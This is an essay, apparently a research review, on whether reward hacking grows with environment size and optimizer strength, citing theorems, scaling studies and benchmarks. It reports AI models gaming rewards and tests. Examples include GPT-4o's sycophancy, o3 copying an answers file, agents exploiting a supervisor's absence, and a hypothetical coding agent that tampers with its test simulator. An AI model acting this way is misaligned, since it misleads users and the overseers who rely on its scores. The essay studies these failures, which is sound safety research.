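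Averages would also hide it. If vulnerable users' approval rose from 50 to 90 percent and nobody else's changed, overall approval would rise by less than one percentage point. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had already advised developers to check how a system treats its worst-off user as well as the average one, and here the two checks would give very different impressions.

The researchers simulated the users in these experiments and decided how many were vulnerable. So the study shows that training can find and target a small group of vulnerable users when one exists, but not how many real people would reward manipulation. The experiments also used language models from 2024, which are now old, although the mechanism doesn't depend on their age.

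A well-known case with real users followed in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

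OpenAI traced the problem to its rewards. The update had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, according to the company's explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI said that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model had gained approval, the proxy reward, at the expense of helpfulness, the true reward.

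The deployment's size and the effort needed to search it did little to prevent reward hacking in this case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them rated a single reply, OpenAI would collect half a million ratings a week. The model also didn't need a long or complicated plan, because agreeing with someone is easy and works in almost any conversation, and a slightly more flattering reply can earn slightly more approval.

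The short horizon that protects a recommender's users from slow manipulation also contributed to flattery in OpenAI's model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on short-term feedback. A person may like a flattering answer today and regret following it next month, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction. Training on later outcomes would narrow that gap, but it would also give the model an incentive to influence people over longer periods.

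OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. Its evaluations didn't catch the problem, though some testers thought the model was slightly off. But users in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of people, rated the new version well, and the company released it. The A/B tests measured much the same kind of approval that OpenAI had trained the model to win, so a sycophantic model was likely to pass. In the terms of *No Free Checker*, the company relied on a judge too similar to the one used in training.

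This is the strongest evidence in any of these domains that a deployed system hacked its reward, because the behaviour reached real users and the developer blamed the reward. But the evidence is the developer's own account, and outsiders can't repeat the training with and without the ratings to measure their effect. The developer also withdrew the model quickly partly because the flattery was so obvious. A model that flattered only the most receptive 2 percent of its users, as in the simulated study, might have stayed in service much longer.

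## Whether larger environments contain more exploits

Premise 4 is that exploits are no denser and no easier to reach in open-world deployments than in games. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a reason to doubt it. Longer programs are more likely to contain bugs, and by analogy, a more complex agent with more available strategies is more likely to have some way of hacking its reward.

Suppose that each part of a system independently has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that yields undeserved reward. A system with ten parts has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one flaw, while a system with 500 parts has more than a 99 percent chance. But on average 1 percent of the parts are flawed at either size, so this example alone doesn't show that exploits become denser as systems grow.

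### The reward channel as part of the environment

Outside a sealed simulator, an agent may be able to act on whatever produces its reward. A robot playing a physical board game, for example, could tamper with the sensor that counts the points. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists four things an agent might interfere with: the human feedback that trains its reward model, the observations the model scores, the code that runs the model, and the hardware that stores the resulting reward.

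Some of this interference takes very little skill. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person watching. The hand needed access only to the space in front of the camera, not to any computer.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits that come from a flawed reward from exploits that come from an environment with too few constraints, though they say the boundary is fuzzy because reward and environment together define the task. In one example of a flawed reward, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. That trick works equally well on a small table and in a huge warehouse. A larger environment mainly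 adds exploits that come from missing constraints, because it contains more tools, files and people that the designer forgot to consider.

These additions don't necessarily make exploits denser. If a delivery company stores its reward calculation on one server, it still has one server after it expands to a hundred cities, and a system that acts at random becomes less likely to stumble on that server. A chat assistant, by contrast, talks with the person who rates its replies in every conversation, so it can influence the source of its reward in every trial, however many users it has.

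Designers can also remove exploits without shrinking the environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models that use software tools, stricter protections cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and left success on the intended tasks almost unchanged. Protecting the evaluation process helped most, followed by restricting access to files.

### Density in a growing environment

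A simple hypothetical model illustrates how exploits can become more numerous without becoming denser. Suppose a system can act in S situations, and the number containing an exploit grows in proportion to Sᵃ. The density of exploits, meaning the share of situations that contain one, is then proportional to Sᵃ⁻¹. As S grows, the density falls if a is below 1, stays constant if a equals 1, and rises if a is above 1.

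Suppose a small environment has a million situations, ten of which contain an exploit, and a large one has a million times as many situations. The last column applies to a system that tries situations at random and uses any exploit it finds.

| Environment | Exploits | Density | Chance of a hit in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| Large, a = 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% |
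| Large, a = 1 | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| Large, a = 1.5 | 10 billion | 1 in 100 | almost 100% |

The large environment always contains at least a thousand times as many exploits as the small one. But at a = 0.5, a system with the same search budget is about a thousand times less likely to find one. Growth with a above 1 can't continue forever, since the density of exploits can't exceed 100 percent.

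The value of a depends on how many details an exploit requires. Suppose that each of the fifty yes-or-no facts describing the street is equally likely to be true or false, and that an exploit works whenever twenty specific facts have particular values. The exploit is then available in one in 2²⁰ situations, or about one in a million. Adding fifty unrelated facts multiplies the number of situations by about 10¹⁵, but the exploit is still available in about one in a million of them. If some of the added facts create new exploits, the density rises.

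Extra actions make an exact sequence harder to hit by chance, so they are more likely to dilute exploits unless they also create new ones. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible when a larger environment adds useless actions than when it only adds irrelevant detail.

How often a system hacks its reward also depends on things other than density. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* includes the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Each extra disk triples the number of legal positions. The puzzle contained two kinds of planted hack, a hidden copy of the solution and a bug in the game's logic, and these remained available as it grew. Yet most models hacked more often on harder puzzles, possibly because solving the puzzle honestly had become more difficult while cheating had not.

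### When a proxy is hackable

A related question is whether a proxy reward allows any exploits at all. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Switching from one of these policies to the other then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. The robot has eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms it might clean. If the designer forgets the kitchen and rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never ranks two policies in the wrong order, because the one room it leaves out is worth no more than either of the others. But if the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because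 it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

Now suppose the robot can act at random. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, which earns half a point on average from each reward. Another always cleans just the kitchen, which earns one point from the owner's reward but nothing from the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom. The first policy scores higher on that proxy but lower on the owner's reward, so that proxy is now hackable too.

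Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, a region where every action probability can shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same reward (a *trivial* proxy) or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does (an *equivalent* proxy).

The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum over states and actions. Each reward is multiplied by the number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. If two nontrivial rewards rank policies differently, some small change in these visit counts increases expected reward under one and decreases it under the other, and an open set of policies always has room for that change. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal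 under the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because both sets still contain an open set.

The situation is better if the robot has a finite list of policies, such as the original eight. Skalse and colleagues state that there is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that their proof needs an extra condition: the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on a single line. The simplest exception is a list of two policies. A proxy must either rank them in the same order as the true reward, which makes it equivalent, reverse the order, which makes it hackable, or rank them equally, which makes it trivial. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight, and most lists of three or more policies meet the condition.

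These theorems hold for finite environments of any size. If the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, a small grid has no more unhackable proxies than a city. If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, a larger environment probably makes the designer's job harder, because an unhackable proxy can't reverse the true reward's ranking of any pair of policies, and there are more pairs to get right. The robot's eight policies form 28 pairs, while the 4³⁵ deterministic policies on a 35-square grid form about 7 × 10⁴¹.

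The open-set theorem fits real systems less closely as environments grow. A neural network in a large environment has far fewer parameters than there are action probabilities, so it can't adjust each probability separately, and the policies it can represent contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that unhackable proxies exist for some infinite policy sets that contain no open set, but not for others. Still, a proxy would be unhackable for a network with many parameters only if it agreed with the true reward about almost every small change to those parameters.

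### Existence and discovery

A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. The definition requires only one pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or training would never produce either policy. Such a pair may also be harmless. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable simply because it gives no reward for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to come across a policy that does so while it learns to wash dishes.

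Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that future work should weight each reversed pair by the probability that training encounters it, which would bring their measure closer to exploit density. Until then, their theorems rule out defending a deployed system on the grounds that a reasonably good proxy may have nothing to exploit, but not on the grounds that the system will probably miss the exploits that exist.

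*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same idea to agents that plan or train inside a model of the world. It calls such a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to the real environment. On policy sets that contain an open set, this is again unavoidable unless the model is trivial or equivalent to reality. But large reversals require long plans. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the model and the real environment can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε points each as long as

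planning horizon < √(ε/δ).

The planning horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead that count towards the agent's reward, and δ is the model's largest error in predicting the probabilities of what happens next. The bound on possible reversals grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose a designer can tolerate reversals of up to one point. If the predictions are off by at most 0.01, the agent can safely plan almost ten steps ahead, and if they are off by at most 0.0001, it can plan almost a hundred. Longer episodes, which are one way an environment can be large and hard to search, can therefore also allow more serious exploits.

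### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to provide to prevent a very capable agent from causing a disaster. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent receives a proxy reward, learns how its environment works, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

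They compare this agent with two others. One chooses its policy without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes, and V₀ is the highest true reward it can expect. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. The other agent knows its environment perfectly but optimizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. It might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target, so they assume that its expected true reward, V̄, is much lower than V₀. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between these two values.

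Their main theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p measures *attainability*. A capable agent trying to bring about a particular outcome has some probability of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest such probability for any outcome. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes an unrelated objective. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with the probabilities shown.

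The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Suppose that all outcomes fall into a million groups and the environment makes only one group possible. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy must give a safe outcome the highest reward in most of the groups, which takes about a million times as much information as doing so for one group.

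For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person who picks the better of two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion such comparisons.

In a larger environment, any exact outcome is usually harder to bring about, so p is smaller and a safe proxy needs more information. If the designer provides only as much information as for a smaller environment, the outcome with the highest proxy reward is more likely to be bad. An agent that could search the larger environment thoroughly would therefore be more dangerous there than in a small game.

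However, the theorem makes the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning how much the designer likes one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes blackouts on Tuesdays will also dislike them on Wednesdays.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Here p is the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The bound depends heavily on this claim. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one in a million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the example above requires about 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent,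 there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is attainable, and the bound drops to about 4 bits.

For a broad goal such as avoiding a blackout this year, a capable agent could probably find some way to succeed, so the bound may be small. The case for needing an enormous amount of information therefore depends on the designer's preferences being hard to express in broad terms. Even if the bound is small, a simple proxy could be unsafe, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

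### An agent that knows its environment

Marklund and colleagues also assume that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy reward. Someone who makes the size argument would reject that assumption on the grounds that the agent can't learn that much by trial and error (premise 3) and doesn't start with the knowledge (premise 5). Harwood and colleagues' calculation indicates roughly how much the agent would have to learn.

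The theorem therefore doesn't refute the size argument, and both give the same result for ignorant agents. In Marklund and colleagues' model, simple or random behaviour is safe because causing a disaster takes skill. They give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If it acted at random, it could hardly write a change that the grid's engineers would accept, let alone cause a serious blackout.

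But an agent doesn't need to know everything to do serious damage. Suppose the coding agent earns reward for reducing outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent relaxes the thresholds to reduce outages and changes the simulator so its code still passes the tests. To do this, it has to understand the shutdown code and the simulator, but not the weather or the habits of millions of customers. It could learn this small part of its environment long before it knew the rest, and the theorem doesn't establish how much knowledge is enough to make it dangerous.

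A designer could prohibit changes to the simulator after seeing this happen. Marklund and colleagues accept that any single failure can be fixed once it is identified, but they think there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They also leave open what happens if the designer keeps updating the objective while the agent is working. OpenAI corrected its sycophantic model in roughly this way, but correcting a failure afterwards is too late if the first one is a major blackout.

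Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, states that limited capability can be useful as well as safe. They start from the policies that look best to an agent with no knowledge, and assume that some will turn out better than others. The agent balances its proxy reward against a penalty for moving away from a random choice among these policies. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some strength of optimization that yields more true reward than V₀. Weak optimization favours policies with higher proxy reward, and if the proxy is even slightly informative, those policies are better on average.

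Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable strength exists. It doesn't provide a way to find it, and the improvement may be very small.

### When wider search selects for error

In Arbital's example, a wider search did harm because some of the proxy's errors were large. The same can happen even if exploits are equally dense everywhere. Suppose each behaviour's true reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the proxy is accurate except that it overrates one behaviour in a million by a random amount between 10 and 1,000.

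An optimizer that tries 1,000 behaviours and keeps the one with the highest score has only a 0.1 percent chance of encountering an overrated behaviour, so its true reward will usually be about 0.999. An optimizer that tries ten million will almost certainly encounter several overrated behaviours, and it will choose one mainly because of the size of its error. Its true reward will be about 0.5 on average, no better than a random pick. The exploit density is one in a million in both searches, so premise 4's "no denser" condition doesn't prevent the larger search from selecting an exploit.

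*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies this effect for several kinds of error. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an independent error, and examine what happens when an optimizer keeps only the small fraction of options with the highest proxy reward.

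Stricter selection keeps increasing the true reward if the true reward and the error are both normally distributed, as Arbital also notes. If they have the same spread, on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is real. If the true reward has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail than the normal, the true reward rises at first and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, because further selection stops helping but does no harm.

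In the strong form, further selection reduces the true reward. This happens when errors follow a power law, which makes very large values much more common. Their approximate rule is that keeping less than the top 49 percent of options can be counterproductive if the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14 percent, and safely choosing the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. An optimizer that chooses one behaviour out of a million would be far beyond these limits.

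Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at behaviours whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavy tail, the expected true reward returns to the average for unselected behaviours, because an extremely high score most likely comes from an extreme error. If the errors have a light enough tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward keeps growing with the threshold.

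In these results, heavy-tailed errors can at worst cancel the benefit of selection, because errors that are independent of the true reward don't favour harmful behaviour. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst behaviours have the heaviest-tailed errors, so the expected true reward falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Reward tampering could link large errors to harmful behaviour, since an agent that took over its own reward signal could record an enormous score while doing serious harm.

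It is unclear how common heavy-tailed errors are in deployed systems. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues reported came mainly from samples of at most 30,000 texts, which could easily miss errors that occur once in a million texts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang expect heavier tails in systems that change their own environment, but their evidence is a very simple simulation of a recommender whose suggestions alter its user's tastes.

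*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives an example of how this could happen. An advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which attracts more clicks and makes them seem even more popular. A brief burst of clicks can therefore lead the system to greatly overestimate an advert's appeal. The same could happen to any system whose past choices affect its future scores.

A designer can eliminate extreme errors by capping the reward, and Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents the failure they describe. But a cap only helps against exploits that earn more than good behaviour could. The cleaning robot that closes its eyes gets the same score it would get for a spotless office, so no cap high enough to fully reward a clean office would stop it.

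## Whether stronger optimizers hack more when the environment is held fixed

If a proxy's errors are large enough, a wide search does more harm than a narrow one. The reply to the size argument is therefore that agents will hack their rewards more as they become more capable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of this prediction in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They hypothesize that weaker models exploit surface features that happen to earn reward, such as length or politeness, while more capable ones manipulate the judge and eventually tamper with the tests and tools that produce the score. They propose this to explain published cases, but those cases involve many different tasks and rewards. A cleaner test would give agents of different strengths the same environment and the same proxy reward.

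### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes such a test from 2022, using four simulated environments. Agents controlled a few cars among human drivers on a road network, tightened or relaxed social-distancing rules during an epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents on each one, and scored the agents on the true reward.

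Their main comparison varied the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In smaller checks, they varied the other things they count as optimization power, which are training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
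| Traffic | penalty for acceleration too small | no | no |
| Traffic | penalty for changing lanes too small | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | too little weight on health | no | no |
| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
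| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | no | no |
| Diabetes | health risk in place of treatment cost | yes | no |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it dropped sharply once the networks passed a certain size, usually because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one example, set on a highway with an on-ramp, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the agent's car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. If twenty cars all slow to 90 km/h so that one can merge, their average speed is 90. If nineteen drive at 100 and one stands still, the average is 95, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

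Other cases look less like cheating. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This scored worse on the true reward because the public might resent rules imposed before any visible danger. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Their treatment cost more overall, even though the paper prices an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at 32 cents, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. A patient who cared more about health than money might still prefer that treatment.

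Stronger agents did not lower the true reward under the other four proxies, and they sometimes raised it. In one version of Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so it stayed safe without shooting. A proxy can therefore look harmless in the overall trend even though some agents exploit it.

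The different kinds of optimization power also gave different results. Larger networks did not lower the true reward when the Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training on what appears to be the same proxy did lower it, though the true and proxy rewards both rose at first. Finer control of the cars and more virus testing in the epidemic both lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. Because the proxy reward did not rise, these two results are weaker evidence of reward hacking.

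A designer who checked the proxies beforehand might have missed the problem, because in most of the cases with reward hacking, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated across an agent's trials. Given the abrupt drops, a safe result with a small network is also weak evidence that a larger one will be safe.

This is good evidence that a stronger agent can hack a reward that a weaker one does not, but poor evidence about how often that happens, because the researchers chose the nine flaws themselves. It is also unclear what the extra size contributed. Braking is so simple that even a tiny network could probably have stopped the car on the ramp. Larger networks may have learned to do it because they trained more effectively, not because the smaller ones were incapable of it.

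### Scale improves the proxy too

In those simulators, the proxy stayed the same while the agent grew. Developers of language models usually train the proxy too, so they can use extra data and computing power to make it more accurate. Gao and colleagues measured the effects of both a larger agent and a more accurate proxy in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

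They then optimized language models against each proxy. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the true reward *R*:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they erode. Under best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and it returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles the maximum true reward and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

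Larger reward models had a smaller β, so agents could optimize against them for longer before the true reward fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer than that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement.

The size of the policy, the model being optimized, mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same. This contradicts a simple version of the reply, in which a bigger model automatically exploits its reward more. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought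 neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Some evidence points in the opposite direction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as answer length, possibly because they could write longer answers even when they were too weak to write better ones.

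Better proxies become harder to obtain as optimization increases. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on how much true reward a policy can gain from a set of comparisons:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible responses, K is the permitted divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, this point is 13.3 nats, and the gain is at most about 5.2σ. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 23 percent. Doubling the useful divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

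The formula depends on environment size through p. If prompts become so varied that only a thousandth of the responses are relevant to each one, the useful divergence for 300,000 comparisons falls from 13.3 to 6.4 nats. A developer who extends a model to many new kinds of task without collecting more comparisons should therefore optimize it less. The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a similar third one. It also predicts only that gains stop, whereas Gao and colleagues saw them reverse.

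Experiments in the same paper support the predicted dependence on data. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the true reward.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model to cover the answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same total distance d among k successive reward models would add β·d·log k to the true reward. At the distance where a single reward model reaches its peak, ten successive models would more than triple the gain in true reward. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same after each update. That assumption would fail if the policy learned to mislead the people who make the comparisons.

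### Related models with different training

The experiments with reward models concern single answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests 13 language models on longer jobs with software tools, such as building a data pipeline or searching logs for the cause of a fault. Each job has an honest solution and some shortcuts its designer did not intend. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It listed the files in the task folder, found one containing the answers, and copied them in two steps.

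The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. The developer then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6 percent) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5 percent). The gap was similar in all four task families.

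The benchmark's author, Kunvar Thaman, calls this an observational comparison because the two models' later training differed in other ways besides the use of reinforcement learning. The results for other companies' models are similar. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9 percent, while the rates for four models that OpenAI had trained more heavily with reinforcement learning ranged from 6.8 to 11.8 percent.

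General ability was a much weaker predictor of exploit rates. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of the tasks, the highest share of any model, with no detected exploits. The o3 model completed 87.9 percent but had an exploit rate of 11.8 percent. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning to train Claude, but as one part of a process that included training for safety. The reply is therefore more convincing about models optimized hard for task rewards than about capable models in general.

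Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the same shortcuts available. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and some misleading files. The typical number of steps in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
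| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

For a model with a rate near zero, the increase could be due to chance, but chance could not plausibly explain 13 increases out of 13. The result is consistent with the size argument, even though the harder tasks contained more material to search, because the extra material made only the honest solution harder to reach. For example, a file of answers in the task folder is just as easy to find when the log beside it is ten times as long.

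The environment's protections also mattered, together removing almost nine-tenths of the exploits. Stricter checks on the submitted work cut the exploit rate by 41.5 percent when used alone, and limits on which files the agent could read cut it by 36.9 percent. Neither measure changed the environment's size much.

### When weak exploration keeps the exploit

So far, more optimization has usually meant more opportunity to find an exploit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes agents that kept an exploit because they explored too little. The paper adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, so that language models can play them as text. Each puzzle discussed below gives the agent an observed reward (the proxy) and keeps a hidden score for what the designers wanted (the true reward).

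The first tests used four models that had no training on the puzzles. In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a forbidden square, but the agent loses observed reward for using it only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of observed reward and 13.4 of true reward. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini settled into stepping on and off one rewarded square without going round the track. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps.

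Calling all of this reward hacking is debatable, because the prompt showed the grid and the available moves but did not mention the goal, the rewards or any forbidden square. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its average true reward rose from −9 to 22. The Thinking model averaged 48 without that instruction. They conclude that the missing instruction was not the main cause of the failure, but supplying it closed slightly more than half of the gap between the two models.

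Their training experiments avoid part of this difficulty by comparing the same four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The training method sampled four attempts at a time and reinforced what the model did in the better ones. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both rewards. After training on Boat Race, all four had learned to step back and forth, which earned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models about 22 points of observed reward but almost no true reward.

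The Thinking model earned 24 points of observed (proxy) reward by completing laps, the intended behaviour. This was slightly more than the trained models earned from the loop, so better search would not have favoured the loop and might have led the models to complete laps. But none of the sampled attempts included a full lap, so training could not reinforce that behaviour.

A player moving at random would have a similar problem. The track consists of the eight outer squares of a 3×3 grid. With four possible moves at each step, a random player has a 1 in 16 chance of stepping on and off a particular rewarded square in its next two moves, but only a 1 in 65,536 chance of completing a lap in its next eight. Language models do not move at random, but their habits can narrow the search just as much. The models could read the grid and head for the nearest reward from the start, which left them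 little reason to look further.

Several standard remedies failed. Giving the model credit for individual steps made no difference in the two puzzles where Çağatan and Zhao tried it. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit, and a longer record of previous moves did not help. A small bonus for varied output had no effect in Boat Race or Absent Supervisor, and one ten times as large made the models incoherent.

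These results complicate premise 3, because an agent with too few trials can miss good behaviour as well as exploits. If the exploit is closer than the intended behaviour to what the agent already does, limited search favours the exploit. A larger environment would then make the problem worse if it moved the intended behaviour further away. The premise offers protection only when acceptable behaviour is easier to find than the exploit, as it is for a robot that starts from skilled human demonstrations.

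They also complicate the reply, because the largest model did better in some ways. In Absent Supervisor, the more successful runs of the 7-billion-parameter model finished training with an observed reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model finished with about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower for the larger model, but it is 15 points for both in these rounded figures. The larger model apparently exploited the supervisor's absence about as much while becoming better at reaching the goal. Çağatan and Zhao also stopped the larger model's run early because of the expense, so further training might have changed the result.

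### Changing the agent and the environment together

All of these studies vary the agent much more than the environment. They can show whether a stronger optimizer hacks more or less in one environment. Premise 3 compares the number of trials with the size of the environment, so testing it requires varying both.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) partly answer this question in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small grids, trees and random environments with 2 to 512 states, along with pairs of true and proxy rewards that ranged from similar to very different. They then gradually increased the optimization pressure, from nearly random behaviour to the best policy for the proxy. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased.

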